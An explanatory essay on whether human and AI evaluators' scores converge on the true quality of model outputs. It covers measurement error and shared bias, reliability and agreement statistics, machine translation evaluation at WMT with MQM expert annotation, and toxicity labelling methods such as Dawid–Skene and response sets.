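# Whether human and AI evaluators' scores converge on the true quality of model outputs

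## What it means for a score to converge on true quality

Companies that build AI models, and the people who buy and study them, judge the models largely by scores. An evaluator reads a model's output, such as an answer, a translation, or a piece of code, and gives it a mark or picks the better of two outputs. The evaluator may be a person or an AI judge, a language model prompted or trained to score other models' outputs. Companies use these scores to choose which model to train further and which to release, and users use them to choose which to trust. The scores may or may not approach the outputs' real quality as ratings accumulate and evaluators improve. Examiners faced the same measurement problem with student essays in the nineteenth century.

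Suppose a citizen asks a chatbot on a government website who qualifies for a benefit, and the chatbot explains the eligibility rules correctly but leaves out the application deadline. An AI judge instructed to compare the answer with the official rules gives it 9 out of 10. A caseworker gives it 4, because anyone who relies on the answer may miss the deadline. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer, describes a version of this case with two human reviewers in an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times, and argues that the reviewers are judging different things. The AI judge's and caseworker's scores average 6.5. Adding a hundred more caseworkers and a hundred more runs of the judge would give a very precise average, but it would still be hard to say what that average measured.

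### Three standards of quality

True quality means how good an output is by the standard that the evaluation serves. For the chatbot's answer, one possible standard is whether the income limit it gives matches the regulation, which anyone can check by reading the regulation. Arithmetic, quotations and much programming can also be checked for correctness.

A different standard is the output's later consequences, such as whether the citizen applied in time, the patient got better, or the code still ran a month later. These are usually what people care about most, but they are hard to use as evidence because they arrive late and for only some outputs. Luck also affects them, since a citizen given a perfect answer may still forget to post the form.

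Much of what language models write, such as a letter of condolence, can't be scored against a known fact or a later event. The best available standard is the considered judgement of informed people, meaning what readers who know the subject would conclude if they had the relevant facts and time to think. Borsboom (2005), in *True scores*, traces the idea to 1888, when Francis Edgeworth proposed to treat "the mean judgment of competent critics" as the true mark of an essay, and each critic's distance from that mean as error. But if the critics' mean is the true mark by definition, their average will converge on it however badly they judge. The standard is meaningful only if judgements must actually be considered and informed to count, so that the average of ten thousand hurried raters can still be wrong.

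The choice of standard can change how an AI judge ranks. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges on three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled test items. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels are expert readers' preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record whether an answer is objectively correct. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three on every benchmark.

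Some kinds of quality may not fit on one scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* discusses concepts, such as poverty or the quality of a PhD programme, that lose part of their meaning when reduced to a single number. "Helpfulness" seems to be another such concept. In these cases it makes more sense to ask about accuracy, completeness and tone separately than to ask whether an overall score converges.

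### Three claims under one word

Convergence can mean that the average score stops changing as ratings accumulate, that human and AI scores come to agree, or that scores get closer to true quality. Only closeness to true quality bears on whether to trust the scores, and neither a stable average nor agreement between humans and AI implies it.

An average score can stabilise at a value that differs from the output's true quality. If most reviewers don't notice that a chatbot's answer leaves out deadlines, its average score will settle too high. Agreement between human and AI evaluators doesn't show that their scores are accurate either. A developer could train the AI judge on those reviewers' scores, and the two would then agree closely and both pass the defective answer.

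*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that evaluators' average scores can be reliable without matching true quality. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Pooled over all the items, each panel's average was highly reliable on every scale, meaning that a similar panel would have produced nearly the same scores. The two panels agreed less well with each other, best on the 0–5 scale and worst on 0–10. If two reliable averages differ on the same scale, they cannot both equal true quality. Because the items were the same on every scale, the differences in agreement between scales cannot reflect changes in the items' quality.

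### The measurement model

A simple equation separates the claims:

rating = true quality + shared bias + noise

Noise is error that differs from rater to rater, such as when one is tired or another misreads a line. Shared bias is error that evaluators have in common about a given output, such as extra credit for a confident tone. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, writes the scores of a panel of AI judges in the same form.

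When *n* people rate the same output independently, their noise partly cancels, leaving a typical error of σ/√*n* in the mean, where σ is the standard deviation of a single rater's noise. Collecting four times as many ratings halves this error. Averaging does not reduce the shared bias, because it is in every rating. As *n* grows, the mean therefore converges to true quality plus shared bias.

Suppose answer A has a true quality of 6 and answer B a true quality of 7. Raters share a bias of +1.5 towards A, perhaps because A is longer and better formatted, and the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 2. As ratings accumulate, A's mean approaches 7.5 and B's approaches 7, so the gap settles at 0.5 in favour of the worse answer. With *n* ratings for each answer, the standard error of the gap, which is the typical distance between the observed gap and 0.5, is 2 × √(2/*n*). If the noise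 follows a bell curve, the chance of ranking the two wrongly can be calculated from the gap and its standard error.

| Ratings per answer | Standard error of the gap | Chance that A comes out ahead | The same chance without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 64% | 24% |
| 25 | 0.57 | 81% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 96% | 0.02% |

More ratings would bring the scores closer to the answers' true quality if the raters were unbiased, but the bias means that they only make the wrong ranking look more certain. A bias of +1.5 towards both answers would make both scores too high but leave the ranking unchanged, because bias distorts a comparison only when it affects the things compared unequally.

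Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) created this situation deliberately in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*. They assembled answers from a bank of true and false statements and defined an answer's quality as the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones. They then added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to some answers, regardless of quality, and had AI judges compare the answers in pairs. After all the comparisons, only half of Llama-3.1-8B's top five answers were among the actual five best, and extra comparisons did not improve the result. Several stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five, although they were tested on only one to three sets of answers. So better evaluators can reduce a shared bias, at least one as crude as this, but collecting more ratings does not.

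The equation leaves out a term for raters who mark everything harshly, which Li and colleagues include. It also treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though few raters would insist that it is. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that treating ordered categories as evenly spaced numbers distorts estimates in a way that more data cannot correct. The same paper criticises the best-known evaluation schemes for the more basic assumption that observed ratings directly represent quality.

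### Why ratings alone cannot reveal a shared bias

The settled ratings of 7.5 for A and 7 for B could come from true qualities of 6 and 7 with a bias of 1.5 towards A, from true qualities of 7.5 and 7 with no bias, or from true qualities of 5 and 7 with a bias of 2.5. Raising A's true quality and lowering the bias by the same amount leaves every rating unchanged, so an analyst who has only the ratings has no grounds for choosing among these accounts. Disagreement between raters would expose a bias that half of them held, but not one they all shared.

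Xu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for pairwise comparisons, where the bias is tied to a feature such as elaboration. They then measure how much evidence the data provide for dividing apparent quality into true quality and bias. Across 48 sets of comparisons by real AI judges, that evidence was zero to four decimal places, and it was still zero when they collected 26 times as many comparisons. They then changed the design so that the same content appeared in a terse and an elaborate version. The two versions are equal in quality by construction, so any systematic preference between them is bias. With this design, the evidence was above zero and grew with the number of answers.

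Some analysts publish scores "corrected" for length. Without outside evidence, such a correction assumes that quality and length are unrelated. This was true of the constructed answers, and the correction raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 0.50 to 0.82. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, humans tended to rate longer summaries higher. The correction therefore removed real signal about quality, and the success rate fell from 0.52 to 0.43.

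### Reliability, validity and agreement

Reliability is how consistently evaluators give the same output the same score, while validity is how well the score measures the quality it is meant to measure. If five caseworkers mark a chatbot's answers using the same out-of-date rulebook, their scores will be consistent but wrong.

The equation explains why reliability offers so little protection. Statisticians define it as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between outputs, which for a mean of *n* ratings is

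reliability = Var(quality + bias) / (Var(quality + bias) + σ²/*n*)

Bias that raters share counts in the numerator of reliability, just as quality does. With enough ratings, reliability therefore approaches 1 however large the bias is. Norman and colleagues found that a single judge can also be consistent but biased. Qwen 3 8B scored above 0.95 for agreement with its own earlier verdicts, yet it favoured one position on the page in about 69% of verdicts, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased judge.

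The average of several raters' scores can be reliable even when the individual raters agree little with one another. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three volunteers scored participants' work on three tasks, and their scores correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.39. The paper treats that range as the practical ceiling for an AI judge, which seems too pessimistic. On the image task, where the volunteers correlated at 0.39, the AI judge correlated at 0.58 with their mean, because averaging had removed some of the noise. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of *k* raters who correlate at *r* as *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which is about 0.65 for three raters at 0.39.

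The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Borsboom's definition of validity, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Even a competent evaluator's scores can fail to meet this definition. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an AI judge meant to find false assertions by AI agents working in a team. The judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, including those in which an agent was only reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error under the same scoring rule. Because the mix of false assertions and reported mistakes differed between the set-ups being compared, the error biased the comparison rather than just adding noise.

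Most published evidence about evaluators concerns agreement, and the common statistics for it answer different questions. Percentage agreement is the plainest. Suppose a caseworker and an AI judge each pass 90 of 100 answers and fail 10, and their verdicts match on 84. That sounds good until one works out what two evaluators would achieve by handing out passes and fails at random in those proportions: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

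κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), about 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement with the human labels on MT-Bench went with a kappa of about 0.48. Chance does not fully explain the drop, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if the labels were evenly split between two answers. Some of the difference probably comes from ties, which their percentage leaves out.

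Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If the caseworker gives three answers 3, 5 and 7 and the AI judge gives them 6, 8 and 10, the correlation is a perfect 1 although the two never agree on a mark. The difference doesn't affect the ranking, but with a pass mark of 6 the caseworker passes one answer and the AI judge passes all three. Li and colleagues instead use the intraclass correlation, which falls when two raters' marks sit at different levels. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that the scores of two small open models correlated at 0.53 with each other but at only 0.28 and 0.34 with people's, and that the models marked about 23 and 10 points higher than people did. AI judges may well match one another because they make the same mistakes.

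All of these statistics compare evaluators with each other. They are evidence of validity only when there is independent reason to think one side of the comparison is right.

### What a test of convergence needs

A convincing test needs five kinds of evidence, each of which excludes a different way of being fooled.

- A reference measure, which is evidence of quality that does not depend on the evaluators under test, such as a checked fact or a later outcome. It rules out scores that have settled in the wrong place. The reference has to work on a different principle from the scores. A physicist who doubts a mercury thermometer can check it against a gas thermometer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's article explains, because the gas thermometer does not presuppose the law in question. A second panel of similar raters is just another mercury thermometer. Sunkavalli shows that a bias which the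 reference and the judges share in equal measure passes for quality; his method for estimating less symmetrical contamination needs at least two references, and both real panels he tried failed its preliminary check. Each model under comparison also needs reference data of its own. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a correction calibrated once and applied to two models can name the wrong winner with high apparent confidence.

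- Repeated ratings of the same outputs, with a record of who gave each one. They measure the noise, and they rule out an average that moved because stricter or kinder raters turned up. They can also convict a judge without any reference, since two contradictory verdicts on one pair cannot both be right. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, swapped the order of answers and looked for circular preferences. Even the best of the 13 models they compared were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, and people did poorly too. What such tests cannot do is acquit. A judge that always picked the longer answer would pass both. Consistency did track accuracy closely across the models, but Feng and colleagues needed benchmarks with human labels to find that out.

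- Outputs of deliberately altered quality. Delete the deadline from a complete answer and the score should fall; add empty padding and it should not rise. This rules out scores that follow presentation. The constructed answers and paired versions of Xu and colleagues belong here. Such tests cover only the faults that somebody thought to plant.

- Ratings hidden from one another. They rule out agreement by copying, and they keep the noise independent, without which the √*n* rule fails. Tallam describes a controlled study in which crowdworkers saw an AI model's suggested labels before choosing their own. Their choices moved towards the suggestions and their confidence rose, and the same model later scored better against the labels it had influenced.

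- Scores and the reference measure, tracked together on the same outputs over several dates. Convergence is the shrinking of a gap, and a single date gives only the gap's size. Scores alone will not do, because they can rise when outputs improve, when evaluators turn lenient, or when developers train models to please the evaluators. If the mean score goes from 7.0 to 7.8 while the reference measure, on the same scale, goes from 6.0 to 6.2, the gap has widened from 1.0 to 1.6 during what looks like a good year. A bet comes with a date on which somebody has to pay, but for a score someone has to schedule the comparison and find the money for it.

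## Machine translation: crowd ratings, expert error counts and automatic metrics

Machine translation has the longest record of people and programs scoring model outputs, and most of it is public. Much of the record comes from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which held its first evaluation campaign in 2006 and now runs one every year. Companies and research groups submit their systems' translations of texts the organisers release, and people rate the translations. In a companion task, other teams submit automatic metrics, programs that score translations, and the organisers measure how closely each metric agrees with the human ratings. A sentence has many good translations and no answer key lists them all, so true quality here means the considered judgement of people who know both languages well.

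### Three ways to score a translation

BLEU, which dates from 2002, scores a translation by its overlap with a reference, meaning a version by a human translator. Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned on Friday after the vote", and a machine writes "The minister resigned on Monday after the vote". The machine's sentence shares 7 of its 8 words with the reference, 5 of its 7 two-word runs, 3 of its 6 three-word runs and 1 of its 5 four-word runs. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these fractions and lowers it if the translation is shorter than the reference, which it isn't here:

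(7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) = 0.5

"On Friday the minister stepped down following the vote" is a correct translation, but it shares no run of three words with the reference and scores 0. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, which reduces the effect of such cases, but the score still measures wording rather than meaning. Learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET are neural networks designed to improve on this, mostly by training on past human ratings.

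In direct assessment, a rater scores each translation from 0 to 100. WMT adopted it as the official method in 2017, after using five-point scales and then rankings (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021, *Experts, Errors, and Context*). To save money, WMT used researchers and crowd workers as raters. Crowd workers rating translations into English compared them with a reference translation instead of the source text. This puts human translations at a disadvantage, which may differ from the reference simply because someone else wrote them. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) suggests that this helped a German–English system reach apparent parity with humans in 2019.

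Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, replaces the overall mark with a list of errors. A professional translator highlights each error in the text, gives it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and grades its severity. In Freitag and colleagues' version, a major error, which could mislead the reader, carries a penalty of 5 points. A minor error carries a penalty of 1 point, or 0.1 if it concerns punctuation. A segment too garbled to separate into individual errors carries a penalty of 25. The score is the average of the annotators' totals, and 0 is perfect.

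Suppose the machine had written "The minister resigned at Monday after the vote". One annotator marks "Monday" as a major mistranslation and "at" as a minor grammar error, for 6 points. A second also marks a missing comma, for 6.1. A third overlooks "at" and gives 5. The sentence scores (6 + 6.1 + 5)/3 = 5.7. The paraphrase that BLEU scored 0 has no errors, so its MQM score is also 0, the best possible in MQM.

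Anyone who reads both languages can check the complaint about "Monday", but they can hardly check a mark of 62 out of 100. The point values assigned to errors are more arbitrary. The MQM standard recommends 10 points for a major error. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. That is evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show that a major error harms a reader five times as much as a minor one.

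### The experts overturn the rankings

By 2018 the quality of the raters had come into question. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), from a team at Microsoft, defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between human and machine translations' scores. Poor rating makes parity under this definition easier to achieve, because noise in the scores hides real differences. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) reexamined the paper's claim of parity and found that human translations scored significantly higher on the texts originally written in Chinese. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and they saw a wider gap between human and machine translations.

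Freitag and colleagues at Google then tested the ratings themselves on a large scale. They used WMT's 2020 test sets for English–German (1,418 segments of one or more sentences, from 130 documents) and Chinese–English (2,000 segments from 155 documents). For each language pair they chose ten "systems", including three sets of human translations into German and two into English. Six professionals per language pair marked errors under MQM, with three assigned to each segment, and made over 100,000 annotations in all. They saw the systems without names and in random order. A separate group of professionals and a crowd also rated the translations on a common 0–6 scale, to separate the effect of the rater from the effect of the scale.

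The ranks for English–German were as follows. The last column gives MQM error points, where lower is better.

| Translations | WMT raters, 0–100 | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM rank | MQM points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2.25 |
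| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2.33 |
| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 2.35 |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2.45 |
| Online B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.48 |
| Online A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.99 |

Human P is the most instructive row. Linguists had produced it by rewording an existing human translation as much as they could. WMT's raters put it last, while both groups of professionals put it above every machine. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easy to check against the source. If so, this is a shared bias. (WMT's English–German raters were in fact a mix of researchers and translators, although the paper's abstract speaks of crowd workers.)

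The rankings differed even more for Chinese–English, where WMT did use a crowd. The crowd rated only one human translation and ranked it last of nine. The MQM experts ranked both human translations highest, with 3.43 and 3.62 error points, compared with 5.03 for the best machine translation. A system from DiDi ranked second under WMT but ninth of ten under MQM. Overall, the WMT and MQM rankings correlated weakly for English–German and negatively for Chinese–English.

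The choice of raters seems to have mattered more than the choice of instrument. When both groups used the same 0–6 scale, professionals ranked all five human translations above all the machines, while the crowd put a machine first for Chinese–English and one of the human translations seventh. Some of this difference may be noise, because the professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowd gave one. The instrument mattered more for single segments, where the two groups of professionals correlated at only about 0.5 on Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

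Even expert ratings are noisy. For Chinese–English, the harshest annotator deducted an average of 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient 3.50. Freitag and colleagues resampled their data and found that reproducing the full MQM ranking with an expected tau of 0.9 required 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. These figures measure how fast the experts' ranking stabilises, but are based on the assumption that the full set of MQM ratings is correct.

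Surprisingly, almost every automatic metric submitted that year matched the MQM ranking of the machine systems more closely than WMT's human ratings did. Learned metrics were among the best, though simple overlap metrics did about as well on average. But when human translations were included in the comparison, the metrics' average tau with MQM dropped from 0.64 to 0.12 for English–German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese–English. Like the crowd raters, the metrics undervalued the human translations.

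### Metrics against a second expert panel

If metrics can beat a crowd, they should also be compared with experts. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) used test sets that several groups of people had rated, and treated one MQM panel's ratings as the truth. It ranked the other human panels and the metrics together by how well they agreed with that panel, and ensured that no annotator sat on two panels.

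Their main measure, soft pairwise accuracy, asks whether an evaluator orders translation systems as the experts do and with similar confidence. For each pair of systems it compares two p-values, which express how strongly each evaluator's scores favour one system over the other. The evaluator earns 1 minus the difference. If the experts' p-value is 0.02 and the metric's is 0.30, the metric earns 0.72 for that pair. The average over all pairs, as a percentage, gives these results:

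| Test set | Best second human panel | Best metric |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | 96.5 | 86.8 |
| 2020 Chinese–English | 92.1 | 72.6 |
| 2022 English–German | 94.5 | 94.9 |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 87.2 | 87.7 |
| 2023 English–German | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 95.5 | 93.2 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 80.1 | 86.1 |

The metrics trailed by 10 and 19 points in 2020, and from 2022 they were level or ahead in most rows. This looks like convergence, but the rows aren't strictly comparable over time because the languages and texts change between them and the 2022 rows include metrics built in 2023. The second panel in 2024 used a different protocol, Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark errors and then choose a score from 0 to 100. The 2023 English–German set has only 145 segments. BLEU was statistically level with most of the human panels on that set, so Proietti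 and colleagues suspect poor annotation.

People did worse still when the task was to order translations of the same segment. This may be partly because the measure appears to favour evaluators that score on a continuous scale, whereas people give discrete marks. Proietti and colleagues conclude that it is too early to claim human parity. They also say it's no longer clear what a higher rank means, a problem that better annotation of the same kind might not solve.

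A calculation shows why. Suppose an expert panel's scores vary for three unrelated reasons: the translations' true quality (variance 1), biases that the annotation scheme gives everyone who uses it (0.25), and noise (0.75). A second, equally noisy panel using the same scheme would correlate with the first at 1.25/2, or 0.63. A metric that measured true quality perfectly would correlate at 1/√2, or 0.71. A metric that reproduced true quality plus the scheme's biases would correlate at √(1.25/2), or 0.79. The flawed metric would therefore score higher than the perfect one, and both would score higher than the second panel. Once a metric agrees with the first panel more closely than the second panel does, a further gain in agreement could mean that it measures true quality better or worse.

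### Expert judgement or one annotation scheme

On an optimistic reading, metrics have converged on expert judgement and are less noisy than a panel of people. The 2024 English–Spanish data give this some support. The MQM and ESA panels agreed with each other at about 80, whichever was treated as the truth. COMET-22, a learned metric, agreed with the MQM panel at 82 and with the ESA panel at 87. Its standard version was trained on 0–100 ratings from earlier years, so it is unlikely to have picked up the quirks of either panel. A metric that agrees with both panels better than they agree with each other is probably measuring something real that the panels have in common.

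Human evaluators and metrics may agree on only a narrow part of translation quality. Proietti and colleagues included a control metric that scores a translation without using the source, so it can't detect whether "Friday" has become "Monday". Its agreement with each of the two panels was about 79, statistically tied with that of a second human panel. The translations in that test may have differed mainly in fluency. If so, the humans and the metrics agreed on little more than which text read better.

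On a pessimistic reading, metrics have learned to reproduce the scores of one rating scheme, or even of the particular raters who apply it. Proietti and colleagues cite a 2024 metric that its developers explicitly optimised to match individual raters, and which agreed with them very closely. They also cite evidence that metrics do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text and can miss wrong numbers, genders and word senses. These weaknesses should be smaller in a metric that assessed translations as experts do.

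The organisers of WMT's 2025 campaign made the test harder by choosing longer texts that they expected to be difficult to translate (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report how the metrics performed in 16 language pairs, 14 rated with ESA and two with MQM.

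The controls did poorly this time, which suggests that the harder texts had removed the shortcut, but several established learned metrics did poorly too. Across the 14 pairs with references, CometKiwi-22, one of the best reference-free metrics of 2022, had a soft pairwise accuracy of only 0.53, compared with 0.51 for a control that is not given the translation. BLEU scored 0.77, ahead of COMET-22 at 0.71. General-purpose language models with a simple prompt were among the best at ranking whole systems, with GPT-4.1 at 0.85 and Claude 4 at 0.83. But on individual segments, older metrics that compare a translation with a reference ranked highest. They matched the human ordering in about 55% of comparisons, against 49% for GPT-4.1 and 35% for Claude 4.

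Lavie and colleagues call the success of the old metrics surprising and don't claim to have explained it. They changed the system-level measure and got almost the same order. Harder texts, fewer segments and a wider range of languages may all have contributed. Another likely factor is that some developers use metrics to choose their systems' translations. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) had warned that the automatic ranking might favour such systems and said that the human ranking would replace it. In an analysis of systems that "hill-climb" metrics, Lavie and colleagues recalculated agreement on a selection of systems. COMET-22's agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.77 while BLEU's stayed at 0.77, as one would expect if developers had been optimising for learned metrics and ignoring BLEU.

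On balance, the 2025 results favour the pessimistic reading, at least for the older learned metrics. These metrics did agree with experts on earlier tests, but much of that agreement did not carry over to new texts and languages. The language models' system rankings held up better. It is harder to say whether those models now outperform a second human panel, because the second set of ESA ratings arrived too late for most of the analysis.

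### What the translation record can and cannot test

WMT has more of the evidence needed to test convergence than most evaluation programmes. Separate panels have rated the same outputs, in Freitag and colleagues' study without knowing which system had produced them. Ratings of Human P showed how raters respond when the wording changes but the meaning is meant to stay the same. WMT also invites researchers to submit challenge sets, which are translations chosen to expose particular weaknesses in metrics. In 2025 these showed that some metrics still gave high scores to fluent text that had little to do with the source.

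The record is weaker as a measure of change over time. Languages, texts, systems and rating protocols have all changed since 2020, so no one can attribute the whole rise in agreement to better metrics. The expert standard is changing as well. According to Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025*, Google researchers found that MQM annotations improve when a second pass corrects the first, which means that some of the disagreement between earlier metrics and experts was due to expert error. WMT (2026) has made judging translations in context a primary focus of its next round, which will change the test again.

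The largest gap is the lack of a quality measure independent of the ratings. WMT's official rankings depend on annotators' opinions of a translation, and they include no record of what happened to people who relied on it. Freitag and colleagues mention two proposed tests that come closer to an independent measure. In one, people answer comprehension questions about the translated text. In the other, they use the translation as a hint to fill in words missing from a reference translation. For example, a tenant who has read a translated eviction notice could be asked when she must reply. Enough answers of that kind could help distinguish a metric that tracks quality from one that reproduces the annotators' habits.

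## Toxicity and safety labels: when raters disagree about the right answer

Raters who label online comments or chatbot replies as toxic or unsafe often have no fact to check their labels against, whereas a translator can check "Monday" against the source text. Companies use these labels to train content filters and to judge whether a chatbot is fit for release. The standard of quality is again the considered judgement of informed people, but here people who read a comment carefully and know all the relevant facts can still disagree.

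Suppose a reader posts under a news story, "Anyone who voted for this needs their head examined." Five raters have to label the comment toxic or not toxic, and they split three to two. There are three quite different reasons why they might:

- Carelessness. Someone skims the comment or clicks the wrong button.
- Ambiguity. The instructions call a comment toxic if it insults people, but don't say whether an insult to millions of unnamed voters counts.
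- Values. Two raters understand the comment and the instructions in the same way, but one of them thinks political argument should leave room for rudeness.

Carelessness is the only source of disagreement that fits the measurement model's definition of noise and averages out across ratings. If the same people label the comment again a week later, their careless errors will mostly change, but the other disagreements will persist. Clearer instructions should then remove disagreement caused by ambiguity. Any remaining disagreement probably reflects different values, and collecting more ratings will measure it more precisely but won't reduce it.

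### Majority votes and the Dawid–Skene method

The usual way to turn several ratings into one label is to take the majority. This works well against careless errors. If each rater is right 80% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of eleven about 99%. But a comment that splits raters 51 to 49 gets the same label as one that splits them 99 to 1. Majority voting also counts a careless rater's vote as much as a careful one's.

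In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that weights raters by their accuracy, even when nobody knows the right answers. It starts with the majority label for each comment and calculates how often each rater would be wrong if those labels were true. It then uses these error rates to estimate the probability that each comment is toxic, recalculates the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

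A simple case shows where the information comes from. Asha labels 95% of comments correctly, and Ben and Carl label 70% correctly. Half of the comments are toxic, and each rater errs equally often in both directions. An analyst who sees only their labels would find that Asha agrees with Ben on 68% of comments and with Carl on 68%, while Ben and Carl agree on 58%. Write *a* for a rater's accuracy and *c* for 2*a* − 1, which is 0 for someone who flips a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. If the raters err independently given the truth, then for any two of them

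2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = *c*₁ × *c*₂

The three agreement rates give products of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.16. Asha's *c*² is therefore 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.16 = 0.81, so her *c* is 0.9 and her accuracy is 95%. The same calculation gives 70% for Ben and Carl. (The square root could also be −0.9, so the analyst has to assume that the raters do better than chance.)

Suppose that Asha labels a comment toxic and the other two label it not toxic. These votes have probability 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855 if the comment is toxic and 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245 if it isn't. If half of all comments are toxic, this one is toxic with probability 0.0855/0.11, or 78%, so the method labels it toxic despite the majority vote. If only a fifth of all comments were toxic, the probability would be 47%. Over many comments, half of them toxic, the majority would be right 89% of the time, compared with 95% for Asha alone.

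The result depends heavily on the assumption that the raters err independently given the true label. Suppose Ben and Carl learned the rules from the same faulty handout. Each is still right 70% of the time, but they make most of their mistakes together and agree on 90% of comments. The same formula then puts their accuracy at 95% and Asha's at 70%. When she alone labels a comment toxic, the method puts the probability that it is toxic at under 1%, although the correct figure is 88%.

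Differences in values can break the assumption of independent errors in the same way. If most raters tolerate rude political talk and a minority doesn't, raters within each group will agree with one another far more than they would if their errors were independent. Dawid–Skene cannot represent a rater who disagrees on principle, so it will tend to treat the minority as inaccurate.

### Forced choice and response sets

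Ambiguity also causes a problem when developers check an AI judge against human labels. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) trace this problem to the format of rating tasks. Most tasks use forced choice, in which a rater must pick one option even if two seem reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues propose using response sets instead, in which the rater selects every reasonable option.

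Forcing raters to choose one label loses information that can change what a filter does. Suppose 30% of people choose "toxic" for the comment about voters. If everyone else thinks that label is indefensible, then 30% of people find it reasonable. But if 30% of the others would have accepted either label, the share who find "toxic" reasonable is 30% + 0.3 × 70%, or 51%. A filter that removes a comment when at least half of people find "toxic" reasonable would keep this one in the first case and remove it in the second, even though the forced-choice labels are the same in both.

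AI judges also have to pick one option when two are reasonable, and they differ in which one they tend to pick. Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a judge that had picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, the estimates ran from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. A judge can therefore score well against forced-choice labels because it happens to favor the same option as people do. Another judge can agree with people about which options are reasonable and still score badly because it favors a different one.

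The effect on rankings can be large. Guerdan and colleagues ranked eight commercial models as judges on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments with toxicity labels, and checked how consistent each judge's allow-or-remove decisions were with people's. The judge ranked first under forced choice was about 30% less consistent than Mistral Small, which ranked seventh. The final version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers nine models and 11 rating tasks and puts the shortfall at up to 31%. These figures are for bad cases. On a set of sentence pairs where raters judge whether one sentence follows from the other, the judge with the highest Cohen's kappa was also the best on the practical task.

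The "human decisions" in these comparisons are partly constructed, because the existing datasets contained only forced-choice labels. Guerdan and colleagues modelled the missing response sets by assuming a rate at which people who picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They held this rate constant within each task and varied it over the range they had estimated for the AI judges. The experiments therefore show that forced choice could badly mislead a developer choosing a judge, but how often it does depends on what real people would put in their response sets.

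It is also unclear whether response sets are the better standard. Someone may find the label "toxic" defensible and still think, on balance, that the comment should stay up. A filter based on the labels people find reasonable will remove more comments than one based on the label they would choose, and some of the change in ranking comes from this change in the target. Still, response sets are useful because they distinguish a rater who is sure from one who is torn, which forced choice can't do.

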